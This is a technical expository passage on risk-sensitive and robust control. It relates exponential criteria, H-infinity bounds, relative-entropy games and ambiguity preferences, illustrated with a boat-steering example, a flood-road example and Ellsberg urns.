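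For the rule u = −kx with k between 0 and 1, the most harmful disturbance is a constant wind w. It pushes the boat out until the boat settles at x = w/k, where the cost per step is (1 + k²)w²/k². Dividing by w² gives the largest amplification, 1 + 1/k². This is 3.62 for the LQG rule, 2.28 for the risk-sensitive rule at θ = 0.2, and 2, the lowest any rule can achieve, for a gain of 1.

The bound can be restated as a game, since it holds if an opponent who pays γ² for each unit of energy can never make a profit. According to de Souza, Shaked and Fu (1995), researchers recognised very quickly that H-infinity design could be treated as a zero-sum game in which nature picks the worst disturbance. Setting the charge γ²w² equal to w²/(2θ) gives

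γ² = 1/(2θ).

The risk-sensitive rule at θ = 0.2 therefore guarantees an amplification of at most 2.5, and its actual amplification is slightly lower. This relation also explains why breakdown occurs. At θ = 0.25 the bound is 2, which is the lowest amplification any helmsman can achieve, so no rule can meet the bound for a higher θ.

*State-space solutions to standard H2 and H∞ control problems* gives the general test for whether a bound is achievable. A controller that achieves it exists if and only if two Riccati equations both have positive definite stabilising solutions and every eigenvalue of the product of these solutions is less than γ² in absolute value. When the helmsman sees the boat's position exactly, the equation for P is enough. The second equation is for estimating the state from imperfect measurements.

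Usually, many controllers meet a bound that is looser than the tightest possible one. For γ² = 2.5, any constant gain between about 0.82 and 1.07 meets the bound. In *Relations between H∞ and risk sensitive controllers*, Glover and Doyle (1988) described all the controllers that satisfy a given bound and showed that the one maximising a certain entropy integral is the optimal steady-state risk-sensitive controller. *State-space formulae for all stabilizing controllers that satisfy an H∞-norm bound* (1988) treats the same connection for a general linear system with separate inputs for control and disturbance and separate outputs for performance and measurement.

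In the boat's problem the integral has a direct meaning. Any sequence of gusts can be broken into regular oscillations of different frequencies, from a steady wind to one that reverses at every step. If A(ω) is the amplification at frequency ω, the risk-sensitive cost per step of a linear rule is

−(1/2θ) × the average over all frequencies of ln(1 − 2θA(ω)).

Maximising the average of the logarithm therefore minimises the risk-sensitive cost. The H-infinity bound concerns only the worst frequency, while the integral depends on all frequencies, and the cost is infinite if amplification exceeds the bound over any range of them. With a gain of 1, the amplification is 2 at every frequency, which gives a cost of 4.02 per step at θ = 0.2. The risk-sensitive rule lowers the cost to 3.50 by amplifying steady winds more and high frequencies less. A designer who cared only about the worst frequency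 would prefer the gain of 1. The risk-sensitive rule therefore satisfies an H-infinity bound but usually does not achieve the lowest possible worst-case amplification.

Başar and Bernhard made the game the starting point of the whole design method in *H∞-Optimal Control and Related Minimax Design Problems*, whose second edition (1995) is the standard account of the approach. Designers had tried similar ideas in the 1960s. According to the book's opening chapter, *A General Introduction to Minimax (H∞-Optimal) Designs*, these attempts didn't produce a general enough way to construct robust controllers because the relevant theory was still at an early stage.

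### Three routes to a robust controller

Ortega and Braun's robust case, where β is minus infinity, is one way to get from risk-sensitive to robust control, but it doesn't lead to H-infinity control. An H-infinity game always penalises the opponent by γ² per unit of disturbance energy. The robust case has no such penalty, so the opponent can make the disturbance arbitrarily large and the controller has nothing to optimise.

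**A free opponent with bounded choices.** Letting β go to minus infinity works if the reference model rules out gusts above a certain size. Suppose the boat is one step from the end of its course, the remaining cost is u² + x′², and no gust exceeds 1 in either direction. The worst gust pushes the boat further off course, so the helmsman minimises u² + (|x + u| + 1)². The best correction is −1 at x = 1 and −2 at x = 3, where the averaging rule would give −0.5 and −1.5. The minimax rule is not linear, because it cancels any displacement up to 1 completely and larger ones only in part. It depends on the size of the largest possible gust but not on how likely each gust is, so a designer has to know that size.

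Completing the square gives an exact equivalence at a fixed β, without taking any limit. As long as θ is below breakdown, the risk-sensitive rule is also the best rule against an opponent who incurs a penalty of 1/θ per nat. Because this penalty is quadratic in the disturbance, the same rule meets the H-infinity bound γ² = 1/(2θ).

*Deep Forward-Backward SDEs for Min-max Control* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2019) shows the corresponding result for nonlinear systems in continuous time. The equation for the best risk-sensitive cost is a special case of the equation for a game in which an opponent pushes the system. In this special case, the opponent acts through the same channels as the noise and incurs a penalty of v²/(2θ) per unit of time for a push v. No separate constant is needed here, because changing the variance of continuous noise would take infinite relative entropy. The opponent can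 therefore only push, and the ordinary noise remains in the game.

They tested the result by training neural network controllers for a simulated pendulum and quadcopter against this opponent, which they removed after training. The total variance of the pendulum's state was 26 per cent lower than with a risk-neutral controller when noise was low, and 10 per cent lower when noise was high. For the quadcopter, the reductions were 16 and 11 per cent. Training against the opponent thus produced the steadier behaviour expected of a risk-averse controller, though the test covered only two simulated systems.

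**Vanishing noise.** H-infinity's deterministic game also appears in the limit where the variance σ² of the gusts shrinks to zero while θ grows as 1/(2γ²σ²). A gust of size w then takes w²/(2σ²) nats, and each nat carries a penalty of 2γ²σ², so the opponent's total penalty is always γ²w². The penalty per nat goes to zero, but the penalty for a given gust stays the same because the gust becomes less probable under the reference model and therefore takes more nats.

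The helmsman's gain stays the same throughout this limit because it depends only on θσ². The constant in the risk-sensitive cost shrinks to zero, leaving the deterministic game. The equation Wang and colleagues use for nonlinear systems has the same structure. Its noise term is proportional to 1/θ and drops out as θ grows, while the term for the opponent's push remains.

Letting β go to minus infinity therefore removes the penalty on the opponent if the reference model is fixed, but if the noise shrinks at the matching rate, the penalty remains and the controller's cost stays finite. Ortega and Braun take the first limit, whereas the H-infinity literature they cite concerns the second, or the exact equivalence at a fixed β.

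### What the 2011 derivation added

Control theorists also had the entropy version of the game by 1996, when Paolo Dai Pra, Lorenzo Meneghini and Runggaldier used the Donsker–Varadhan formula to turn risk-sensitive control problems into dynamic games. Applied to θ times the total cost, the formula gives the certainty equivalent for a negative β. Lleo and Runggaldier (2025) restate it in *Exploratory Randomization for Discrete-Time Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian (LEQG) Problem*.

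The equivalence was therefore known before 2011, and Jacobson had already found the symmetry between a hostile and a helpful environment for linear systems. Dai Pra and his colleagues start from an exponential cost and obtain relative entropy as its dual. Ortega and Braun instead derive the exponential criterion from the information cost, which they apply to the agent as well as the environment.

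The 2011 derivation does not change the controller for a linear system. It gives a reason to choose an exponential criterion over other ways to penalise variability, but that reason is only as strong as the derivation's conditions on information cost. The older work provides the condition 2θP < 1, which is missing from the 2011 derivation and limits how much distrust the system can tolerate.

### Controllers with random or costly actions

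Two recent results bring relative entropy to the controller's side of the game, though in different ways.

Lleo and Runggaldier study a controller that adds Gaussian noise to its own actions to learn about a system with uncertain parameters. The helmsman would steer by ū + v, where ū is the intended correction and v is deliberate noise with variance Ξ. Their opponent, which they call Nature, can shift the means of the gusts and of this steering noise, with a relative-entropy penalty on both shifts.

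They find that Nature leaves the steering noise unbiased. When the helmsman makes the best correction, a small change in steering has no first-order effect on the cost, so Nature gains nothing by starting to shift the steering noise. In their numerical example, with 25 steps and θ = 1, Nature's shift of the steering noise is zero to four decimal places at every step, while its shift of the system noise is not.

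The steering noise still has to be small enough. If Ξ is large, Nature can bias the noise at little penalty and gain without limit by shifting it together with the gusts. In the boat's problem at θ = 0.2, the variance must be below about 0.29. The explicit scalar condition that Lleo and Runggaldier print would allow 0.87, because one denominator has the wrong sign. The matrix condition from which it should follow is correct, and their numerical example satisfies that matrix condition.

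Their version of the duality also lets Nature shift means but not variances. This gives the right steering rule, since the inflated variance affects only the constant term in the cost, but it makes the cost too low. For the boat at θ = 0.2, without steering noise, the constant would be 1.88 per step instead of 3.50.

Lleo and Runggaldier suggest that the duality justifies the entropy terms that other researchers add to learning problems to encourage exploration. The support for this is limited, because the relative entropy in their game is a penalty on Nature, and the helmsman gets no reward for being unpredictable. Steering noise only worsens the helmsman's result under the criterion, so a helmsman free to choose Ξ would set it to zero. Exploration helps only through what the helmsman learns, which the criterion leaves out. Their helmsman therefore differs from the bounded agent of the 2011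 model, whose randomness comes from an information penalty on its own choices.

*Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (Kataoka, Teranishi and Fujisaki, 2026) studies a controller closer to that agent, because it is penalized for relative entropy. Suppose the boat moves continuously, with random gusts of unit variance per unit of time, and steering at rate u carries a penalty of u²/(2α) per unit of time. Steering changes the distribution of the boat's path by a relative entropy of u²/2 nats per unit of time, so the helmsman's penalty is 1/α per nat, as it is for an agent with inverse temperature α. The opponent pushes at rate v and is penalized 1/θ per nat.

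The helmsman's best steering is −αV′ and the opponent's best push is θV′, where V is the cost still to come and V′ is its slope. Together they move the boat at −(α − θ)V′ and contribute −(α − θ)V′²/2 to the equation for V. A single helmsman with inverse temperature α − θ and no opponent would contribute the same term. Since θ is −β, this inverse temperature is α + β, the sum of the 2011 model's two parameters.

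Kataoka and colleagues express the combined problem through the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes relative entropy. For an order ρ other than 1, the divergence of P from Q is

(1/(ρ − 1)) ln E_P[(dP/dQ)^(ρ−1)],

where dP/dQ is the ratio of the two probability densities, and as ρ approaches 1 the formula gives relative entropy. A higher order puts more weight on places where P is much more likely than Q. For two Gaussians with unit variance and means 2 apart, the divergence is 1 at order 0.5, 2 at order 1 and 6 at order 3.

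The controller steers the distribution of its path towards a target. The target is the path distribution of the uncontrolled system with each path weighted by exp(−C/λ), where C is the path's total cost apart from steering. Kataoka and colleagues prove that minimising the divergence of order ρ from this target is equivalent to risk-sensitive control if ρ = 1 + λθ. In the boat's problem λ is 1/(α − θ), so the order is α/(α − θ). The order is above 1 for a risk-averse controller and between 0 and 1 for a risk-seeking one. The result covers both signs of θ, whereas an earlier formulation with a hostile player covered only risk aversion.

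Under the equivalence, the risk-sensitive steering is ρ times the steering that minimises the divergence. With α = 1 and θ = 0.5, for example, the order ρ is 2, so the helmsman has to steer twice as hard as in the divergence-minimising solution. As θ approaches α, the order goes to infinity, because the opponent's penalty for pushing approaches the helmsman's penalty for steering.

Kataoka and colleagues interpret a high order as making the controller avoid paths that are rare under the target, and a low order as making it give more priority to covering all the paths that are common. But their conditions let the controller steer in every direction in which the noise acts, so if the problem is smooth enough, the controller can reproduce the target exactly and the divergence is zero whatever the order. For a fixed λ, the order then affects only the scale of the steering, not which distribution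 is best. Their interpretation can matter when a controller has a restricted form, such as a small neural network, and can't match the target.

The conditions are also much stricter than those for Jacobson's game. Control and noise must act through the same channels, and the penalty on control must be smaller in directions where the noise is stronger. A boat whose rudder acts in one direction while the wind pushes it in two does not meet these conditions, although the linear-quadratic game for it may still have a solution.

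## Whether risk aversion and distrust of the model can be told apart

The steering rule for θ = 0.2 is equally suited to a helmsman who knows the statistics of the wind and dislikes variation in cost, and to one who cares only about the average cost but fears that the statistics are wrong.

The driver's choice has the same two explanations. At β = −0.2 the driver values the coast road at 5.88 and takes the inland road. Perhaps the driver accepts that floods have probability 0.2 and has the exponential utility function 5(1 − e^(−0.2t)) for a payoff t. Or perhaps the driver is neutral to risk, doubts the figure of 0.2, and looks for the flood probability that gives the lowest average payoff after adding 5 units for every nat of departure from the model. Both drivers arrive at 5.88. They also agree for every other set of payoffs and every other reference model, so an observer who watches them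 choose between roads will never see them differ. (The helpful environment that mimicked a hostile one needed different payoffs and matched it for only one reference model at a time.)

Economists call such theories observationally equivalent, but the difference still matters for advice. If a meteorologist proves that the chance of a flood is exactly 0.2, only the second driver should switch to the coast road.

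### Multiplier and variational preferences

Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought the second reading into economics in 2001 under the name of multiplier preferences. A plan f gives an outcome f(s) in each state s of the world, and u measures the utility of outcomes. The value of the plan is

min over p of { Σ p(s) u(f(s)) + k Σ p(s) ln(p(s)/p0(s)) },

where k is the penalty per nat, or 1/|β|. (Hansen and Sargent write θ for k, which is the reciprocal of the θ in the boat problem.) Slides by Strzalecki, for *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, list applications to monetary policy, taxation and asset prices, and give tractability as the advantage over other departures from expected utility.

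Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini generalised the formula in 2006. Their variational preferences replace the relative entropy term with a function c(p), called the ambiguity index, which sets how much the agent discounts the threat from each model p. If c is infinite for every model except p0, the agent maximises expected utility. If c is zero inside a set of models and infinite outside it, the agent plans for the worst model in the set. The constraint form, which has a fixed budget of nats, is one such case. Ortega and Braun point out that their certainty equivalent is also variational. They add that their agent chooses at random, favouring better options, whereas a variational agent always takes the best one.

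Strzalecki (2011) gave a set of axioms that distinguishes relative entropy from the other possible indices. It adds Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle and some technical conditions to the axioms of variational preferences. Under this principle, if two plans have the same outcome in some states, changing that shared outcome in the same way for both plans should not change which of them the agent prefers.

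This leads to relative entropy, in outline, as follows. The sure-thing principle allows the agent to rank plans by a sum with one term for each state. A variational agent's ranking stays the same when every plan gains the same amount of utility in every state, because this adds the same constant to every plan's minimum. A sum over states has this property only if each term is a linear or an exponential function of utility. Aversion to ambiguity then leaves either the average of u or the average of −exp(βu) with β negative. The free energy formula turns the second into a minimum with a relative entropy penalty.

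The observational equivalence arises because a multiplier agent ranks plans by the average of −exp(βu) under p0, just as an expected-utility agent with utility function −exp(βu) would. Choices that depend on the weather can reveal this combined function, but not how much of its curvature comes from u and how much from β.

So multiplier preferences can't explain every case of ambiguity aversion. With Ellsberg's urn of 30 red balls and 60 blue or green ones, people typically prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but prefer a bet on "blue or green" to a bet on "red or green". The second pair of bets only adds a win on green to each bet in the first pair, so this pattern violates the sure-thing principle. No multiplier agent whose states are the three colours can produce it, whatever its p0 and β. A variational agent can, if c is zero for every possible composition of the urn and infinite for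 every other distribution. It then ranks bets by their lowest chance of winning, which is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, but 2/3 for "blue or green" and 1/3 for "red or green".

### Lotteries with known odds

The two drivers choose differently when they face a lottery whose odds neither doubts. Suppose the payoff depends on a fair ten-sided die instead of the weather, with 0 paid on a one or a two and 10 on any other roll. The risk-averse driver still values the gamble at 5.88 and would rather have a sure 6. The distrustful driver trusts the die's odds, so values the gamble at 8 and takes it over the sure 6.

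Strzalecki uses a framework introduced by Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann in 1963, in which each state of the world leads to a lottery instead of a fixed outcome. The opponent can change the probabilities of the states but not those within the lotteries. Choices between lotteries therefore depend only on u, and β can be inferred from any extra caution the agent shows about the states. His paper uses this to show how the parameters of multiplier preferences can be measured from choice data.

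Suppose a driver values the die at 7.05 and the coast road at 5.88. The value of the die fits an exponential utility function with coefficient 0.1, which assigns utility 6.32 to a payoff of 10 and 4.45 to a payoff of 5.88. For the coast road to have a utility of 4.45, β must be about −0.16. The driver is therefore both risk-averse and distrustful, and fears a flood probability of about 0.41. An observer who had seen only the choice of road and attributed all the caution to distrust would have put the feared probability at 0.65.

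The test assumes that the driver accepts the odds of the die. A driver who suspects that the die is loaded, and distrusts it exactly as much as the flood records, would value both gambles at 5.88, just as a risk-averse driver would. Lotteries can therefore detect only a difference in trust between sources of uncertainty.

### The opponent in Ellsberg's two urns

Ellsberg's other problem involves such a difference. Two urns each hold 100 balls in two colours, one of which wins. The first urn has 50 balls of the winning colour, and the second has an unknown number. A single draw pays 1 for a winning ball and 0 otherwise. Ortega and colleagues recount that most people bet on the known urn, and that most of them stay with it when the experimenter then announces that the other colour wins.

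A pessimistic prior can explain the first bet but not both, because it would have to give black and white each a chance below one half in the unknown urn. Savage was among those who chose this way, against his own theory. Ortega and colleagues suggest that people may hold a uniform prior over the compositions and still discount the urn because they distrust that prior. Others might value the unknown urn more highly, for instance if they know and trust the person who set up the experiment.

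Applying the formula requires deciding where the opponent acts. The unknown urn has two uncertain steps, the composition and the draw, and the generalised optimality equation allows a different β for each. We assume a uniform prior over the 101 possible compositions, from 0 to 100 winning balls.

| β for the composition | β for the draw | Known urn | Unknown urn | Preferred urn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
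| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | neither |
| −1 | −1 | 0.380 | 0.380 | neither |
| −1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.458 | known |
| 0 | −1 | 0.380 | 0.419 | unknown |
| −2 | −1 | 0.380 | 0.345 | known |

In the second row, the opponent acts on both steps with the same β. The recursion then depends only on the distribution of the final payoff, and each urn wins with probability one half, so the known and unknown urns are both worth −ln(0.5e⁻¹ + 0.5) = 0.380. An agent who is equally cautious about every chance event therefore values both urns below their average payoff of 0.5, but shows no aversion to ambiguity.

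In the third row the opponent acts only on the composition. A composition with n winning balls is worth n/100, and the unknown urn is worth −ln of the average of exp(−n/100), which is 0.458. The opponent lowers the average share of winning balls from 0.50 to about 0.42. Because it responds to the bet, it does this whichever colour wins, so the formula reproduces a pattern that no single prior can.

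In the fourth row, surprisingly, an agent who distrusts only the draw prefers the *unknown* urn, because part of that urn's uncertainty lies in a step that the opponent can't alter.

The last row shows that ambiguity aversion appears even when the opponent influences the draw, provided the opponent is stronger at the composition. Let x be the share of winning balls, let r be the β for the composition divided by the β for the draw, and let b be 1 − exp(β for the draw). With both parameters negative, the agent's value for the unknown urn is the logarithm of the average of (1 − bx)^r, divided by the β for the composition. If r is above 1, the curve (1 − bx)^r bends upwards, so uncertainty about x raises its average. Because the β for the composition is negative, this higher average gives the unknown urn a lower value than the known urn. If r is below 1, the curve bends downwards and the preference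 reverses.

This qualifies Ortega and Braun's claim that some degree of minimaxing "in the spirit of a risk-sensitive controller" accounts for Ellsberg's finding. An ordinary risk-sensitive controller applies one β to everything the environment does, as in the second row. The preference appears only if a separate, stronger opponent chooses the composition.

Their agent's preference is also harder to observe because its choice is random. With α = 10 and the values in the third row, the agent bets on the known urn only 60 per cent of the time. An experimenter would need many bets to distinguish this agent from one that picks an urn by tossing a coin.

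### What the agent sees before betting

Ortega and colleagues draw a decision tree for the same problem and give the composition its own adversarial node. This node comes first in the tree, followed by the bet and then the colour of the ball. They conclude that the agent leans towards the known box whichever colour wins.

In this tree, the first node sets the box's composition and the second is the bet. The recursion works out the best move separately after each history, so the agent in the equations, unlike Ellsberg's subjects, knows the composition when it bets.

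With β = −1 at the composition and otherwise rational play, the agent in the recursion bets on the unknown box when that box holds more than 50 winning balls and on the known box when the unknown one holds fewer. Under the opponent's odds, it bets on the known box about 56 per cent of the time, because the opponent favours compositions with few winning balls. But it is not avoiding ambiguity, since it already knows the composition when it bets. Seeing the composition first makes the game worth 0.614, compared with 0.5 for the known box alone.

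Putting the bet first, then the composition, then the draw fixes the problem. The agent then has to choose a box without knowing what is in it, and the values are those in the third row of the table. The original order would also work if the planner required the same bet at every composition, but the recursion cannot enforce this.

### Smooth ambiguity preferences

Peter Klibanoff, Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji had separated the two steps in 2005, without an opponent. In their smooth ambiguity model, the agent has a probability μ(m) for each model m, as well as the probabilities that each model gives to outcomes. The agent ranks plans by

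Σ μ(m) φ( Σ p(s|m) u(f(s)) ).

The inner sum is the expected utility of the plan if model m is right. The function φ describes the agent's attitude to uncertainty about models, as u does for outcomes. If φ is a straight line, only the average model matters and the agent is indifferent between Ellsberg's two urns. If φ bends downwards, the agent dislikes plans whose expected utility varies from model to model.

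Choosing φ(t) = −exp(βt) with β negative gives the third row of the table. With this φ, the smooth model also has an opponent, who can change μ at a penalty of 1/|β| per nat but cannot change the probabilities within each model. The multiplier agent's opponent changes the probabilities of the states, so its effect depends on what counts as a state. If the states in the two-urn problem are the colours of the drawn balls, the opponent can change all the odds of the gamble on the unknown urn. The gamble's value is then 0.380, compared with 0.5 for a lottery with known odds.

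The smooth model also reproduces the typical choices in the three-colour urn. If the number of blue balls is uniform from 0 to 60 and β = −1, a bet on red is worth 1/3 and a bet on blue 0.314, while a bet on "blue or green" is worth 2/3 and a bet on "red or green" 0.648. The agent therefore prefers red in the first pair and "blue or green" in the second.

To measure φ, an experimenter can offer bets on the model itself. This is easy with an urn, since someone can open it and count the balls. The agent in the third row would assign a value of 0.375 to a bet that pays 1 if the unknown urn holds more than 50 winning balls, but 0.495 to a lottery with the same 50/101 chance of winning.

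The smooth model also differs from risk aversion in how it responds to evidence. Suppose the driver is unsure of the flood probability and holds a belief with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.12, roughly what ten days of records would justify. If β = −0.2 applies only to the choice of model, the coast road is worth 7.84. After a hundred days of records, the standard deviation is about 0.04 and the road is worth 7.98. A risk-averse driver with the same average belief values the road at 5.88 in both cases.

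A multiplier agent with a fixed β also stays at 5.88. Records don't change its distrust, because the agent has no list of candidate models for them to narrow down. A designer who wants the agent to become less cautious as evidence accumulates has to change β by hand, so calibrating β is a separate problem.

### A planner with two parameters

Grau-Moya and colleagues built the same separation into a planning algorithm. Their agent moves between states s by choosing actions a. It has a default policy p0(a|s), a belief μ(m|a,s) about the transition probabilities m that follow each action, and a discount factor δ. The value of a state satisfies

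F(s) = (1/α) ln Σ p0(a|s) { E_μ exp(β E_m[R + δF(s′)]) }^(α/β),

where R is the reward and s′ the next state. For each action and each model, the planner takes an ordinary average over next states. It then combines the models using β, as in smooth ambiguity with an exponential φ, and combines the actions using α.

Suppose a move leads to a reward of 1 or a loss of 1, and the planner knows that each has probability one half. The move is worth 0 to this planner for any β. If the planner instead considers every probability of reward from 0 to 1 equally likely, the move is worth −0.98 at β = −400 and +0.98 at β = 400. A risk-sensitive controller with β = −400 would value the move at almost −1 even with known, equal odds.

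The planner starts with F = 0 everywhere and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that this converges to a unique solution. Neither way of combining values can enlarge a difference between two sets of estimates, so each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor δ. With rewards between −1 and 1 and δ = 0.9, their bound guarantees an error below 0.01 after 66 sweeps. The discount factor also applies to the information penalties, so the best policy is stationary.

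They tested the planner in a grid world where the agent travels from a start tile to a goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, falling into a hole incurs a penalty of 1, and either event returns the agent to the start. Ordinary moves always succeed and incur a penalty of 0.01, but "chance tiles" push the agent onto a neighbouring tile with probabilities it doesn't know. Routes differ in length, in whether the corridor between holes is wide or narrow, and in whether they cross chance tiles. In the first experiment, the agent's beliefs about the chance tiles were uniform and fixed.

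| α | β | Preferred route |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 400 | wide lower corridor, counting on the chance tiles |
| 3 | −400 | wide upper corridor |
| 11 | −400 | narrow upper corridor, with no chance tiles |
| 11 | 400 | narrow lower corridor, across two chance tiles |

The sign of β determines whether the agent takes the upper or lower route, and α determines whether it takes a wide or narrow one. An agent with α = 3 often makes moves it didn't favour, so it plans a route away from the holes. This caution comes from neither risk aversion nor distrust of the environment, but someone who watched the agent take the wide corridor might easily mistake it for risk aversion.

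The values of ±400 are so extreme compared with rewards of 1 that this experiment mainly shows the optimistic and pessimistic limits. The second experiment used milder values and let the agent learn over 300 steps. Each time the agent entered a chance tile, it recorded where the tile sent it, updated its belief and planned again. Grau-Moya and colleagues compared β = 0.2, 5 and 20 with α fixed at 12, and α = 5, 8 and 12 with β fixed at 0.2.

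A lower α led to more exploration, but it could lower the average reward in the long run because the agent keeps making random moves after it has nothing left to learn. A higher β also led to more exploration, but this effect faded as the agent's data made the transition probabilities more certain. The agent with the lowest β did better at the beginning, while the more optimistic agents, with higher β, persisted with bad policies.

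The learning experiment tested only three values of β, all positive, which make the planner optimistic, so it doesn't show how a cautious planner would learn. Grau-Moya and colleagues say that β has no effect on performance once enough data has removed the model uncertainty. An optimistic planner collects that data because it walks onto the chance tiles, but a strongly pessimistic one takes the corridor without them and may never learn that they are safe. Its distrust of the model would then persist, and an observer who expected distrust to fade could mistake it for risk aversion.

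### One attitude or two

Ortega and Braun treat risk aversion and model uncertainty as one attitude, described by a single parameter β. In their account, the prospect of gains or losses distorts the agent's beliefs about what it will observe. Grau-Moya, Braun and colleagues later distinguished risk aversion from model uncertainty. They describe a relative entropy penalty on the state transitions as essentially a risk-sensitive objective, and use the term "model uncertainty" only for a penalty on the unknown parameters that govern the transitions.

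The case for treating risk aversion and distrust of the model as one attitude is strongest in control problems that run for a long time. If Ellsberg's bet instead pays 1/100 for each win in 100 draws with replacement, and β = −1 for both the draws and the urn's composition, the known urn is worth 0.499 and the unknown one 0.457. The luck of individual draws averages out, but uncertainty about the composition doesn't, because the composition is the same for every draw. Risk aversion alone therefore makes the agent avoid the unknown urn. So a risk-averse controller with a prior that reflects its uncertainty about the model acts much like a distrustful one, and its designer has one less parameter to set.

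However, this agreement depends on the payoff being an average over many draws from the same urn. With a single draw the agreement disappears, and most of Ellsberg's subjects still prefer the known urn. A single attitude can reproduce their choices if β varies from node to node, as the generalised optimality equation permits. But making β larger in size for unknown compositions than for known odds effectively introduces a second attitude.

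The case for two attitudes also has a weakness, because someone has to decide what counts as the model and what counts as a chance event within it. In the storm and drain version of the coast road, the value depended on whether the driver was cautious about the storm or the drain. But the payoffs and the overall flood probability don't determine whether the drain's chance of failing is part of the model or its failure is a chance event, like a throw of dice.

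Repeated trials often make it possible to separate risk from distrust of the model. An urn's composition stays fixed from one draw to the next, and a drain's condition stays fixed for a while, but each storm is new. De Finetti's theorem makes the separation exact for an endless sequence of trials whose order the agent considers irrelevant. The agent's probabilities for the whole sequence then determine a unique belief about the long-run frequency, and the trials are independent given that frequency. More data could settle the belief about the frequency, so it is the natural thing for an opponent representing distrust to alter. An event that happens only once is not part of such a sequence, and the line between risk and ambiguity then depends on how the agent chooses to describe the problem.

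## What a risk-sensitive policy guarantees when the model is wrong

A driver who dislikes risk and a driver who distrusts the flood records make the same choices, so they are equally protected if the records are wrong. The certainty equivalent determines how well they are protected.

### A lower bound on the average payoff

For negative β, the certainty equivalent V is the lowest value that any distribution p can give to the average payoff plus 1/|β| times the relative entropy of p from p0. The true distribution is one of these candidates, so it can't give a value below V. If it lies within η nats of p0, then

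average payoff under the true distribution ≥ V − η/|β|.

Suppose the driver's flood probability of 0.2 may be wrong by up to 0.1 nats. The bound for the coast road then depends on β as follows.

| β | Certainty equivalent | Guaranteed average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 7.56 | 5.56 |
| −0.096 | 7.09 | 6.05 |
| −0.2 | 5.88 | 5.38 |
| −1 | 1.61 | 1.51 |

All four bounds hold, so the driver can rely on the highest. As β becomes more negative, the certainty equivalent falls, but so does the amount subtracted for each nat of model error. The guarantee is highest at a β of about −0.096, where the tilted chance of a flood is 0.395. A model with that chance of a flood is exactly 0.1 nats from the reference model and gives an average payoff of 6.05, so no guarantee above 6.05 is possible.

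The same search over β works for any payoff, and gives the value of the constraint form:

lowest average payoff within η nats = max over β < 0 of [V(β) − η/|β|].

*Minimax LQG Control* (Petersen, 2006) proves the corresponding result for costs, with a multiplier τ in place of 1/|β|. It assumes that an unrestricted opponent could make the average cost infinite, which rules out τ = 0. This assumption holds for the boat but not for the coast road. On that road, an opponent with 1.61 nats or more can make the flood certain, so the maximum is reached only in the limit as β goes to minus infinity.

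An average can hide a serious chance of disaster. Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, therefore turn the bound into one on the probability of a bad result. If the total payoff R never exceeds M, then for any level r below M

P(R ≤ r) ≤ (M − V + η/|β|)/(M − r).

For the coast road, with M = 10, r = 0 and β = −0.096, the bound on the chance of a flood is 0.395. That is the exact worst case because the road has only two outcomes, and with more outcomes the bound is usually loose. (Their formula for finding r from a chosen probability omits a division by M and the absolute value around β. As printed, it makes the guarantee improve as the model gets worse.)

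### A fixed penalty and a fixed budget rank the roads differently

With a budget of 0.1 nats, the coast road's worst-case average of 6.05 beats the inland road's 6. The driver should switch to the inland road once the budget exceeds about 0.105 nats, which is enough for the opponent to raise the chance of a flood to 0.4. In the penalty form, the opponent chooses the same 0.4 chance at β = −0.098, but the driver still values the coast road at 7.07. The driver switches only at β = −0.190, where the opponent's change to the odds amounts to 0.43 nats.

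The difference is the opponent's penalty for changing the odds, which only the penalty form adds to the average payoff. At a fixed β, the bound subtracts the same η/|β| for both roads, even though changing the odds cannot lower the inland road's payoff. The inland road's bound is tightest as β approaches minus infinity, where the subtracted term approaches zero. A fair comparison under a budget therefore needs a separate β for each road.

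A designer can still solve the constraint form with risk-sensitive methods by finding the best risk-sensitive plan for every β and keeping the one with the highest guarantee. The search must cover the whole range of β. With a budget of 0.15 nats, the guarantee peaks at 5.58 near β = −0.115, where the plan is the coast road. It then falls to 5.21 at −0.190 before rising towards 6 as the inland road replaces the coast road. An algorithm that adjusts β in small steps could stop at the first peak and wrongly choose the coast road.

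With a fixed budget, unlike with a fixed β, the driver's choices don't depend on the payoff scale, because doubling every payoff doubles every worst average.

### Budgets that grow with the motion

Engineers can seldom state a model error in nats. Petersen lists more familiar sources of error, such as a wrong value for a resistance, dynamics that the model leaves out and nonlinearities that it ignores. Most of these matter more when the system moves further from its resting point. Petersen, James and Dupuis (2000), in *Minimax optimal control of stochastic uncertain systems with relative entropy constraints*, developed a form of robust control for such errors. In the version that Petersen gives, a noise distribution p is admissible if

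relative entropy of p from p0 ≤ average under p of [½ Σ z² + d].

The designer chooses the signal z, which combines the state and the control, and the constant d, a fixed allowance. Larger movements then allow larger errors.

Suppose a current multiplies the boat's displacement x at each step by an unknown factor between 0.8 and 1.2, where the reference model has 1. The effect is the same as shifting the mean of the gust by up to 0.2x, which takes at most 0.02x² nats. Setting z = 0.2x and d = 0 therefore admits every such current. Charging the opponent 1/θ per nat, and crediting it with its budget at the same rate, leaves a risk-sensitive problem with a cost per step of

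(1 + 0.02/θ)x² + u².

The helmsman solves this problem for each θ and chooses the θ with the lowest guaranteed cost, which is 2.37 per step at θ ≈ 0.063. The resulting gain is 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the ordinary LQG rule. *Minimax LQG control of stochastic partially observed uncertain systems* makes the same connection to a "specially parametrized" risk-sensitive problem for systems that run indefinitely and have imperfect measurements.

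The worst model for this helmsman has a current that multiplies the displacement by 1.09 and gusts with a variance of 1.35. Yoon, Ugrinovskii and Petersen show more generally, in *On the worst-case disturbance of minimax optimal control*, that the worst case can take the form of the original system with changed parameters. Here the opponent uses only about a fifth of its budget on the current and the rest on making the gusts more variable, an error the designer never meant to include.

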